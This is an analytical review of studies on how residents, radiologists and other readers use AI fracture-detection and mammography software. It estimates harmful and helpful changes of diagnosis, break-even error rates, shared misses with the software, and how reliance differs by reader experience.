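*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, by Ziegner and colleagues in Leipzig, provides better evidence on residents reading children's X-rays with a commercial product. The team collected 1,672 consecutive X-ray examinations of injured children aged 2 to 17, of which 767 showed at least one fracture. Three residents read every examination. Two were training in paediatric surgery and had three and six months' experience of reading children's X-rays, and the third was a radiology resident with two years' experience.

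The residents knew each child's history and examination findings, as they would at work. They first recorded whether there was a fracture, where it was, and how confident they were, and they couldn't change these answers later. Then they saw RBfracture's output and read the X-ray again. They had no time limit and received no feedback.

The software was right on 87% of the examinations, and residents reading alone averaged the same. Across 5,016 readings with the software, residents changed about 206 diagnoses (4.1%) from wrong to right and about 75 (1.5%) from right to wrong, so roughly one change in four was harmful. By the formula at the start of this section, we would expect about that proportion from readers who switch when they are 70% sure. The average resident missed 100 fractures with the software, compared with 129 without it.

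The published rates also give a lower bound on how many of the software's false alarms the residents rejected, using the method from the previous section. RBfracture's specificity was 83%, so it raised about 154 false alarms in the 905 examinations without a fracture. The assisted residents raised an average of 69, so they rejected at least 55% of the software's false alarms.

The software made its false findings easier to reject by putting a question mark beside findings with low confidence, and 90% of its false findings had one. A resident could have rejected many of them just by discounting question marks, without deciding whether the line on the image was a fracture or a growth plate. The team counted these doubtful findings as positive. A department that ignored them would have far fewer false alarms to catch, but it would also ignore any real fractures among them.

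The residents did less well with fractures. With the software's help, they missed at least one fracture in about 97 of the 767 examinations, while the software itself did so in about 61. So in at least 36 examinations per resident, the software had marked all the fractures and the resident didn't fully accept the result. The true number is higher if the residents caught any of the software's misses.

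The residents used the software differently. One gained mostly in specificity, which rose from 92.9% to 96.3%, while sensitivity rose by less than two points. Another gained 5.7 points in sensitivity and almost nothing in specificity. An average over three people is weak evidence of how the next resident will behave.

A study of children with brittle bones found a similar proportion of harmful changes under quite different conditions. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, by Pauling and colleagues, seven radiologists with an interest in children's imaging read 107 examinations alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with Milvue's software. The software was right on 80 of the 107, fewer than the radiologists got right unaided. On average, each radiologist changed the diagnosis in 18 examinations and was wrong to do so in five, or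 29%.

Sorting those changes by whether the software was right makes them easier to interpret:

| AI result | Examinations | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 8.9 | 1.7 | +8.9 points |
| Wrong | 27 | 4.0 | 3.4 | +2.1 points |

Radiologists gave up a correct reading in 13% of the examinations that the software got wrong and in 2% of those it got right. We would expect this difference if wrong results were misleading them, but the examinations that the software got wrong may also have been harder to read consistently. Radiologists' accuracy on those 27 examinations still rose slightly. A wrong result is unlikely to help anyone, so some of the improvement probably came from practice or from reading more cautiously the second time.

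### When the gains outweigh the losses

We can combine the effects of right and wrong results into a break-even error rate. Let *G* be the number of points by which readers' accuracy rises when the AI is right, *L* the number by which it falls when the AI is wrong, and *e* the share of cases on which the AI is wrong. The average change in accuracy is then:

(1 − e) × G − e × L

This is positive as long as:

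e < G ÷ (G + L)

For all participants in Rainey and colleagues' study, the limit is 13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8), or about 74%. For students it is 13.0 ÷ (13.0 + 9.6), or about 58%, and for qualified radiographers it is about 77%. The program was wrong on 43% of the examinations, which is below all three limits and consistent with the finding that a poor program still helped on average.

The limit is high partly because the participants were so inaccurate that almost any information could help them, so it doesn't show that hospitals can tolerate software that is wrong most of the time. The limit also depends on the problem with the baseline. If seeing all the views of a bone raised accuracy by *b* points with or without AI, the true gain is 13.4 − *b* and the true loss is 4.8 + *b*. Their sum stays at 18.2, so each point of *b* lowers the limit by about 5.5 percentage points. If *b* was 5.6 points,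 which is quite possible, the program contributed nothing on average.

The Leipzig residents were better readers, so they had less to gain from the AI and more to lose. If all their useful changes followed a correct AI result and all their harmful ones followed a wrong result, they gained about 4.7 points when the software was right and lost about 11.6 when it was wrong. That puts the limit on the AI's error rate at roughly 29%. RBfracture was wrong on 13% of the examinations, which leaves a comfortable margin, though a much smaller one than in the online experiment. The limit could be lower still for specialists who make few errors.

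*G* and *L* also depend on the software's error rate. Readers who notice frequent mistakes will probably follow the software less, which reduces both numbers, while readers who have seen only correct results may stop looking closely. A hospital therefore can't assume that values measured with one version of a product will hold for a much better or worse one.

Even a real gain in average accuracy can hide harm to some patients. With AI, the students in the online experiment improved by about 4 percentage points overall. The whole gain came from normal examinations, where accuracy rose from 39.9% to 50.0%. On abnormal examinations, it fell from 63.3% to 59.9%. At those rates, students using AI would miss 34 more abnormalities per 1,000 patients who had one, and raise about 100 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. The fall on abnormal examinations is small enough to be chance. If it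 is real, someone with a broken wrist was better off with a student who had no AI.

The break-even formula gives losing a correct reading the same weight as gaining one. A department might reasonably give losses more weight, for instance if they include fractures that a clinician had already found. If each loss counts three times as much as a gain, the limit becomes *G* ÷ (*G* + 3*L*), which is 48% for all participants and 31% for students. The program was wrong on 43% of the examinations, so with this weighting the students would have done more harm than good by using it.

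The software's errors can also cluster in one kind of injury. Ziegner and colleagues tested it on three fractures that are easy to overlook and can cause lasting damage in children. It detected all 25 fractures at the top of the shin bone, but only 17 of 25 fractures of the radial condyle, on the outer side of the elbow. A resident who adopts wrong AI results at the same rate for every bone would lose far more correct diagnoses at the elbow, although overall accuracy would barely change.

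### Who switches, and how sure they were

The Leipzig residents mostly changed their minds when they had been unsure. They rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). Initial ratings for the diagnoses they later changed averaged between 1.4 and 2.1, depending on the resident, while ratings for correct diagnoses averaged between 3.2 and 3.8. This pattern is roughly what the rule at the start of the section recommends, and it suggests that a confident first reading offers some protection against a wrong box.

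The residents' confidence after a switch also gave some indication of whether the switch was right. All three became less confident when they gave up a correct diagnosis, and the drop was significant in two of them (0.8 and 0.6 points). When they switched to the right diagnosis, confidence rose in two and hardly changed in the third. A department might therefore ask for a senior opinion whenever someone changes a reading and still feels doubtful, but this would catch only some of the harmful switches and would sometimes flag a useful one. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people who correctly changed their answer on AI advice were no more confident than people who had made a mistake. Participants were most confident when they rejected wrong advice.

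Less experienced readers are usually easier to mislead. This was true of the students in the online experiment and of the readers of brain scans described earlier. A false mark strongly affected the inexperienced scan readers and had no effect on the very experienced ones. The moderately experienced were in between, calling 18 of 30 harmless scans unremarkable without the mark and 14 with it.

An experiment in Ankara found an even sharper divide between junior and advanced residents. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The ten residents in their first three years of training recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3%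 when it was wrong. The more advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. They rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents. However, reading a description is easier than reading an image, because someone else has already found the abnormality and put it into words. An advanced resident who knows the rules can see at once that, say, a 10% risk doesn't fit the description.

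A low rate of harmful switching can also mean that people ignore the software. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists whose first decision was correct kept it 85.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice only 10% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists were similarly reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct. The rate of automation bias in its purest form was about 7%.

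The same caution applies to *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which radiographers with specialist training in reporting said they would change their minds in only 1.1% of cases. To show that experience improves judgement, researchers would need to find that experienced readers reject more wrong AI results without rejecting more correct ones. The qualified radiographers in the online experiment came close to this, because they gained at least as much as the students from correct results and lost less from wrong ones.

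### Why mammogram readers were misled so much more

None of these fracture studies found a drop nearly as large as the one in the mammogram experiment from the previous section, where inexperienced radiologists scored 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones.

The study, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, took no unaided readings, so those two figures are not before-and-after scores. They combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and nobody can say how much of the difference is harm. They also can't show how many radiologists gave up a correct opinion, because nobody recorded an opinion before the suggestion appeared. For a fairer comparison, we can add the gain and the loss in the other studies too:

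| Study and readers | Effect of a right rather than a wrong AI result |
|---|---|
| Pauling and colleagues, radiologists | about 7 points |
| Ziegner and colleagues, residents | about 16 points |
| Rainey and colleagues, all participants | 18 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 37 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 57 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 60 points |

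The first three rows adjust for how well people read the same cases without AI, and the Leipzig figure depends on the assumption behind its break-even rate. The mammogram rows are not adjusted this way. Even so, the effect on inexperienced radiologists was more than three times as large as in the online fracture experiment.

Much of this probably comes from the question the radiologists were asked, which was to choose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that the category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so a radiologist who hesitates between "probably benign" and "suspicious" can accept the AI's choice without feeling that anything on the image contradicts it. When the AI draws a box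 in the wrong place on a wrist X-ray, the mistake is easier to dispute because the reader can look for a break in the edge of the bone at that spot. A graded scale also allows more wrong answers. A radiologist who rejected the AI's suggestion but chose another wrong category still lowered the score, so an accuracy of 20% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers copied the AI.

The run of correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists more reason to trust the AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced group, who had read mammograms for an average of five months, gave median ratings of nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two for their own skill. Someone who believes those ratings is right to defer to the AI. In the fracture experiment by Rainey and colleagues, by contrast, the program was wrong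 on 43% of cases from the start, and trust soon fell.

That comparison also makes it unlikely that the planted error rate alone explains the difference, because the fracture program was wrong even more often but misled people less. *Augmentation or erosion?* criticises the planted rate, 30% after the opening run, as far above that of systems in clinical use. A high error rate gives people more chances to be misled, which makes a study's overall accuracy look worse, but it needn't make any single wrong suggestion more persuasive. The kind of error may matter more. Most of RBfracture's false alarms came with a question mark, and software tends to fail on images that look odd to a human too, whereas the researchers chose the errors in the mammogram experiment. Dratsch told RSNA that showing the system's confidence in each result might be one safeguard.

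A newer mammogram study did record radiologists' first opinions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on work led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw an altered suggestion after reading the mammogram themselves, they switched from a correct category to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). The rate was 38% for the least experienced pair and 28% for the most experienced.

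In Leipzig, the corresponding figure was at most about 12% of readings in which the software was wrong. The Milan radiologists were specialists and the Leipzig residents were beginners, so inexperience can't explain the difference. A one-category error on a graded scale seems much harder to recognise than a box around an unbroken bone. The Milan experiment also used an artificial 30% error rate and had only two radiologists at each level of experience, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in a screening clinic.

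## Missing fractures that the software did not mark

A reader can check a false alarm by looking closely at the bone inside the box. A fracture the software misses has no box, so to find it on a wrist X-ray the reader has to search both forearm bones, eight small wrist bones and the near ends of the hand bones, usually on two or more views.

A shared miss is a fracture that both the software and the reader fail to find. The software may contribute to the miss, since a reader who sees no box may search less carefully, or may notice a faint line and dismiss it. But the fracture may also be so hard to see that the reader would have missed it anyway. A hospital might prevent careless searches by changing how staff use the software, but a crack that barely shows on an X-ray calls for a CT scan or a follow-up visit. Audits can overlook shared misses. The Budapest figures from Gurabi and colleagues,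 for example, include fractures that only the radiologist or only the software found, but none that both missed.

### When a fracture is hard for both

The Berlin study shows how much the difficulty of spotting a fracture can, by itself, lower the catch rate. The residents wrote down a diagnosis before they saw BoneView's result, so the software couldn't have influenced that first reading. Oppenheimer and colleagues classed a fracture as obvious if the bone had shifted or broken into several pieces, and as not obvious if the break was a single crack or the bone had not shifted.

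| Fractures | Number | Missed by BoneView | Missed by residents alone | Shared misses expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 181 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Not obvious | 186 | 43 | 53 | 12.3 |
| All | 367 | 48 | 56 | 12.3 |

The last column assumes that the residents' misses and BoneView's were unrelated within each of the two groups. If so, the residents would find about 36 of the 48 fractures that BoneView missed, or 74%, compared with 85% of all 367 fractures. The residents and BoneView probably had more misses in common than this assumption implies, because the fractures in the second row also vary in difficulty. They both missed even one of the obvious fractures, a displaced collarbone on a shoulder X-ray.

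CT scans of the neck provide a more direct measurement. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program on 328 scans, 155 of which showed a recent fracture. Two radiologists labelled every scan without seeing the program's output, and a third settled their disagreements. The program found 133 of the 141 fractures on which the first two radiologists agreed (94%), but only 7 of the 14 on which they disagreed. The study counted a patient as healthy if both radiologists overlooked a fracture, so these figures leave out any fracture that the program and both radiologists missed.

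Some fractures cannot be found on an X-ray, however carefully a clinician looks. Salzmann and colleagues note that one hip fracture in their sample was visible only on CT.

Difficulty also affects how much weight a missing box deserves. Suppose a reader suspects a fracture and then sees that the software has marked nothing. If the reader's errors and the software's are unrelated, then:

odds of a fracture after no mark = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

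If a reader is 80% sure of a fracture and BoneView marks nothing, the probability of a fracture falls to 38%, based on the software's overall sensitivity (87%) and specificity (85%) in Berlin. But if the suspected fracture is a faint crack, sensitivity is 77%, and the probability falls only to 52%. A reader who goes by the software's average performance will therefore give the absence of a box too much weight when the fracture is subtle. Even a 38% chance of a fracture would often justify another scan.

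The Berlin residents said they sometimes felt unsure of their diagnosis, particularly when they had seen a fracture and BoneView's result was negative. Still, they wrongly withdrew a fracture diagnosis only twice in 1,163 examinations.

### Children with brittle bones

The fractures that software misses are not always hard for people to see. Osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle-bone disease, is a genetic condition that affects about one person in 10,000. The bones can look unusual after repeated breaks and healing. Milvue had not specifically trained its software on patients with the condition. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested the software on 107 examinations of 48 children from a London clinic. Nearly nine in ten examinations were of the legs. The images showed 206 fractures, and four in five were already healing.

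The software was right on 74.8% of the examinations, compared with 90.1% in an earlier study of adults. It raised a false alarm on 18 of the 42 examinations without a fracture. The seven radiologists were right on 83.4% of the examinations working alone and 90.7% with the software, even though it was less accurate than they were.

Pauling and colleagues also looked for findings on which at least five of the seven radiologists, reading alone, had disagreed with the software. There were 86 such instances, and the radiologists were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, the software had missed a fracture, which is 65% of the 80 fractures it missed in total. All seven radiologists had found 16 of the 80. The radiologists could clearly catch many of the software's errors, but they made these readings without AI, so the results don't show what they did once they saw its output.

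The minimum catch rates mentioned earlier, 41% for misses and 74% for false alarms, come from the readings with AI. The software missed the fracture in nine examinations, and the average radiologist using it missed the fracture in 5.3. The software produced 18.0 false alarms, compared with 4.7 for the average radiologist using it.

The study's record of changed readings narrows the range for misses. In an average of 1.4 examinations, the radiologist correctly reported a fracture when reading alone, then withdrew the finding even though the software had marked the examination as positive. These examinations can't be among the software's misses, so at most 3.9 of the nine misses went uncorrected, which raises the minimum catch rate to 57%. The maximum is 79%, because in 1.9 of the nine the radiologist withdrew a correct finding and ended up agreeing with the software.

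The record also reveals a difference that the previous section's average concealed. On all 27 examinations that the software got wrong, the radiologists' accuracy rose by about two points in the second session. Separating misses from false alarms shows that it moved in opposite directions:

| Software's error | Examinations | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Net change in accuracy |
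|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fracture | 9 | 0.7 | 1.9 | −12.7 points |
| False alarm | 18 | 3.3 | 1.6 | +9.5 points |

Nine examinations are too few to rely on, but individual fractures follow the same pattern. Of the 80 fractures that the software missed, the average radiologist marked 16.3 in the first session but not the second, and found 6.7 new ones in the second. This lowered the share found by 12 percentage points. Of the 126 that the software marked, the average radiologist dropped 8.7 and found 12.6 new ones, which raised the share found by 3 points. Overall, the average number of fractures missed rose from 41.4 to 47.1 with AI, even though the radiologists missed fewer examinations. An examination counted as positive if the radiologist marked a fracture on any of its images, so a radiologist who dropped one fracture could still get the examination right.

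Where the software had marked nothing, the average radiologist removed 35.3 marks, but 19 of them were false, so removing those was correct. Pauling and colleagues think that the radiologists tended to report too many fractures in these children and that the software reduced this tendency. The radiologists also withdrew false findings in examinations where the software had raised a false alarm. Deference to the software can't explain this, so greater caution in the second session probably contributed too. A group that read twice without AI would have helped to separate these effects.

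Five of the seven readers were consultants with more than five years' experience in children's radiology, and the other two were trainees with six months' experience. The researchers acknowledge that such readers may overrule the software's misses more confidently than non-specialists would. The minimum of 41%, or even 57%, may therefore be too high for an emergency nurse who has rarely seen a child with this disease.

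### Where readers look when the AI misses something

Eye tracking could help show whether readers search less when the software marks nothing. Researchers were using it to study how people look for fractures well before the current products existed. In *The effect of feedback on performance in a fracture detection task* (Donovan, Manning and colleagues, 2005), for example, 36 people, ranging from experts to psychology students, searched for wrist fractures on 32 films. But no published study appears to have tracked where readers look while using fracture software. The best evidence comes from mammography, where readers search soft tissue for cancer instead of following the edges of bones.

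*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The team deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised false alarms in another 14. In the rest, it had correctly marked 26 cancers and cleared six healthy women.

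For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The same people read the same mammograms both times, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the 32-point drop. The older mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues found a 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but it compared two different groups of readers.

But on the healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. As in the brittle-bone study, they did worse when the software missed something and better when it raised a false alarm. They may have recalled fewer women in the second session whatever the software marked, which could explain both changes. If so, their sensitivity should also have fallen on the 26 cancers it marked correctly. If it fell only on the cancers the software missed, the missing marks are a more likely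 cause.

The changes in gaze were much smaller than the changes in accuracy. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When it raised a false alarm, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI results didn't change how the readers looked at the images. It also quotes the team's view that the readers had put less effort into searching when the AI missed a cancer.

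That may be true, but a 6% fall in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The fixation rate can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't measure where in the breast readers were looking. If misjudgement was the main problem, telling readers to search the whole image would do little good.

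These percentages also come from an artificial test. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and the readers had little experience with it. A more reliable program could make them more complacent. In an editorial that Hall describes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to good software may not notice when an update changes its performance.

The researchers suggest that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms, but they also want developers to avoid adding marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering the software's threshold for marking would add marks, so doing both requires more accurate software.

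Looking less at unmarked areas isn't always harmful. Another mammography study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. This is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but it leaves less time to find a cancer that the AI didn't mark.

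Two studies of chest X-rays, which are closer to fracture images, suggest that the effect varies widely between people. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists look for lung lesions with and without boxes that the researchers had arranged to imitate AI output. Twelve of the X-rays showed a lesion but had no box. One radiologist found eight of these lesions when reading without the simulated AI and only two when reading with it. The other two radiologists found more with it, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The average therefore fell only modestly, even though one radiologist had largely stopped finding unmarked lesions. That radiologist followed the supposed AI output in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others.

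The team analysed gaze only for lesions with a correct box. On those images, the boxes led the radiologists to spend about five seconds longer on each X-ray and look at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The reader who missed the unmarked lesions differed from the others in looking at only about half of the lungs, even with the boxes.

Belde, Kapaj and colleagues compared six radiology residents with six expert chest radiologists in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. The residents looked over the images less systematically when they had AI, and this continued after the researchers took it away. The experts' viewing patterns didn't change. But the mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were also experienced, and they missed many more cancers with AI, so it would be risky to conclude that experience protects people.

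### Which fractures are easy to miss

*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the fractures that software and doctors miss. A break in the femoral neck, the short section of thigh bone just below the ball of the hip joint, is rare in young children but can stop the hip from growing properly. The researchers developed a fracture detector for children under eight and tested it on 82 X-rays from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Five doctors read the same X-rays first without the detector and then, at least four weeks later, with its boxes and confidence scores.

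The detector missed 5 of the 26 fractures and raised five false alarms. The researchers then examined its mistakes and those of the unaided doctors:

| Error | Detector | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fracture | Subtle or undisplaced breaks, often behind overlapping bone or on a limited view | Barely displaced breaks at the base of the femoral neck, often when only one view was available |
| False alarm | Growth plates and a normal groove near the hip socket | Slightly irregular growth plates and uneven edges of the hip socket |

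Huo and colleagues call these errors complementary, arguing that the detector tended to mistake normal anatomy for fractures while the doctors tended to miss subtle fractures. Their results don't support this distinction very well. The detector also missed subtle fractures, and each of the three less experienced doctors raised at least 13 false alarms when reading alone, compared with the detector's five. The doctors and the detector could still have missed different subtle fractures, but only a case-by-case comparison would show how often.

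Going by the published totals, the emergency doctors may have caught none of the fractures the detector missed. One of them missed nine fractures alone and five with the detector, which itself missed five. The other missed eight alone and six with it. One senior radiologist missed four fractures with the detector, so must have caught at least one of its five misses. The other missed three, so must have caught at least two. Each had missed the same number without it.

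Many of the fractures that the software missed elsewhere were also small or undisplaced. All 15 neck fractures that the CT program missed had shifted by 3 mm or less, if at all. The location also matters, as with the elbow fractures in the study by Ziegner and colleagues. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite a study in which BoneView did poorly on avulsion fractures, where a tendon or ligament pulls off a piece of bone.

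With the hip detector's help, the less experienced doctors' average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, while the senior radiologists' confidence hardly changed. The Berlin residents also reported feeling more confident when BoneView agreed with them. Much of this confidence is justified, because two readings that agree are usually right. But a doctor and the software also agree when both have missed a fracture, and the doctor may then see no reason to order the CT scan that would reveal it.

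## Overruling the software when it is right

Sometimes the software marks a real fracture and the reader sends the patient home anyway. The Leipzig residents failed to fully accept a correct result in at least 36 examinations each, and the emergency doctors in FRACT-AI also left some of BoneView's correct findings unreported. Hospitals cannot easily eliminate this under-reliance, because clinicians who are free to reject the software's false results can also reject its correct ones, and nobody tells them which results are wrong.

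### Accepting more and catching less

Some readers are better than others at telling right AI results from wrong ones, and some are simply more willing to accept any result. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the first quality, the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures it separately from willingness:

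d′ = z(share of right results accepted) − z(share of wrong results accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the person accepts right and wrong results equally often. Average accuracy can hide the difference between the two qualities. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people given AI recommendations were about as accurate as people given another kind of AI support, but they required less evidence before deciding.

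In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. A second group also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with written explanations. They accepted 77.4% of the correct advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, was about 0.4, compared with 0.3 in the first group, so the fuller display mostly made people more willing to accept advice. The drop in the rejection of wrong advice could be due to chance when all versions of the display are compared, but showing the separate verdicts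 did significantly reduce the rejection rate, by six points.

Average accuracy still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%. Suppose that acceptance rises by an amount *δ* for right and wrong results alike, and that the AI is right on a share *q* of cases. Accuracy then changes by:

q × δ − (1 − q) × δ = (2q − 1) × δ

If readers accept more of the AI's results, right and wrong alike, their average accuracy rises whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With software as accurate as RBfracture was in Leipzig (87%), a 10-point rise in acceptance would raise readers' accuracy by 7.4 points and lower the share of AI errors they catch by 10 points. A department that tracked only average accuracy would have reason to keep encouraging acceptance until its staff copied every result.

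Stubborn people, like the dermatologists described earlier, can also have a high catch rate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, four of them medical. People kept a correct first judgement 80% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but gave up a wrong one for the AI's correct advice only 34% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, the same as for the better-informed car buyers, who rejected far fewer errors. The comparison is rough, because the pooled figures cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

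*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting correct advice. If a community health worker rejects a chatbot's correct answer, she falls back on her training and her supervisors, and the patient gets the usual care. If she accepts a wrong answer, she could give the wrong dose. The argument is weaker for fractures. A nurse who rejects a fracture the software has correctly marked leaves the broken bone untreated until a specialist reads the image, while one who accepts a false mark usually causes an unnecessary cast and a clinic visit. The usual care is also a safe fallback only if the hospital keeps it. If managers cut back on specialist review because they have bought the software, rejecting a correct result could do more harm than having no software.

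### An optional tool in Budapest

Gurabi and colleagues studied what happened when a Budapest hospital made BoneView available and let radiologists decide whether to use it. From 1 to 16 November 2023, the radiologists had no access to the software, and the researchers ran it on the same X-rays afterwards. From 1 to 13 February 2024, the radiologists could consult its output while writing their reports. In both periods, residents read the images first and specialists checked them.

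The researchers counted every fracture as one case and every examination without a fracture as one case, which gave 1,174 cases in November and 1,143 in February. They treated BoneView's "doubt" results as positive. The paper reports how many fractures only the radiologists or only BoneView found, and the other counts in this table follow from its totals:

| | November, no AI | February, AI optional |
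|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 621 | 567 |
| Both found | 482 | 473 |
| Only radiologists found | 71 | 37 |
| Only BoneView found | 63 | 57 |
| Both missed | 5 | 0 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| BoneView's sensitivity | 87.8% | 93.5% |

The radiologists' sensitivity barely changed. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of about 4.5, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. In February, BoneView alone found more fractures than the radiologists who could consult it, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms, 19 to BoneView's 31. Most of BoneView's advantage disappears when the researchers count patients instead of fractures. Of the 405 patients with a fracture, BoneView missed 18 and the radiologists missed 20.

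In February, with BoneView available, the radiologists missed 57 of the 530 fractures it found, or 10.8%. Nobody recorded whether they had opened its results, so they may have missed some of these fractures without ever seeing the boxes, rather than by overruling the software. In November, working without it, they missed 63 of the 545 fractures that BoneView later found, or 11.6%. If they had opened most of the results in February and accepted most of the correct ones, this share should have fallen much further. Perhaps they rarely opened the results, or perhaps they opened them and were unimpressed. A hospital would need to know which before deciding whether to change the workflow or give radiologists a reason to trust the results. Gurabi and colleagues suggest that future studies require radiologists to acknowledge or respond to each AI suggestion, which would also show whether they had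 seen it.

The two periods also had different patients. BoneView's own sensitivity rose by 5.7 points between them, which is unlikely to be chance. A different mix of fractures is a likelier explanation than the paper's, which is that the software became more effective in routine use. The paper names only one version of BoneView, and the program puts its boxes in the same places whether or not radiologists look at them. If February's fractures were easier, the radiologists should have found more of them even without help, so their nearly flat sensitivity could hide a slight decline.

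### Misses that nobody could count

The zero in the table is worth checking against the sensitivity figures. BoneView's February sensitivity implies that it missed 37 of 567 fractures, and the radiologists found 37 that it had missed. The radiologists' sensitivity implies that they missed 57, and BoneView found 57 that they had missed. By these counts, BoneView and the radiologists never missed the same fracture.

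The other totals are consistent with this. In February, BoneView made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76, counting both misses and false alarms. The sum, 144, equals the number of cases on which they disagreed, so they had no false alarms in common either. The statistical tests on whole patients also imply that BoneView and the radiologists never both missed the same patient's fracture. In November, they made 198 errors in total but disagreed on only 182 cases, so they shared eight errors (each counted twice in the 198), of which five were misses and three were false alarms.

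Taken literally, the February figures mean that reviewers caught every AI error. In the team-sensitivity formula, *c* would be 100% while *a* was only 89%, so the radiologists would have been better at finding fractures that BoneView had not marked than those it had. This is hard to believe. If human and software misses were unrelated, about four fractures should have been missed by both, and the chance of no shared misses is roughly 2%. Human and software misses usually overlap more than chance would predict, which makes zero even less likely.

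Some of the complementarity is probably real. BoneView sometimes miscounts fractures by drawing a single box around two neighbouring ones. The researchers gave the example of a 70-year-old woman who had broken both bones just below the knee. If one of the two fractures then counts as a miss, a radiologist would easily correct it. But this can't explain why the patient-level figures also show no overlap, because one box is enough to identify a patient as injured.

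The reference standard is the more likely explanation. A single musculoskeletal radiologist with nine years' experience decided which bones were broken, using X-rays without CT scans or clinical information. That radiologist could easily have missed a fracture too faint for the resident, the specialist and BoneView to detect, and the study would then have counted the patient as healthy and all three as correct. An expert also refined the diagnoses by reviewing cases where BoneView's results differed from the reports, but apparently did not review cases where both indicated no fracture.

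Rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree is called discrepancy analysis. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, advise against it because it produces biased estimates of accuracy. The Budapest researchers improved on the basic method by having a reference diagnosis for every case. They also found some shared misses, including a small fracture at the back of a 41-year-old woman's wrist, but finding these depends on one person noticing what everyone else overlooked.

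A few hidden fractures would hardly affect the headline results but could transform the catch rate:

| Hidden shared misses in February | Radiologists' sensitivity | Catch rate for BoneView's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 88% |
| 30 | 85% | 55% |

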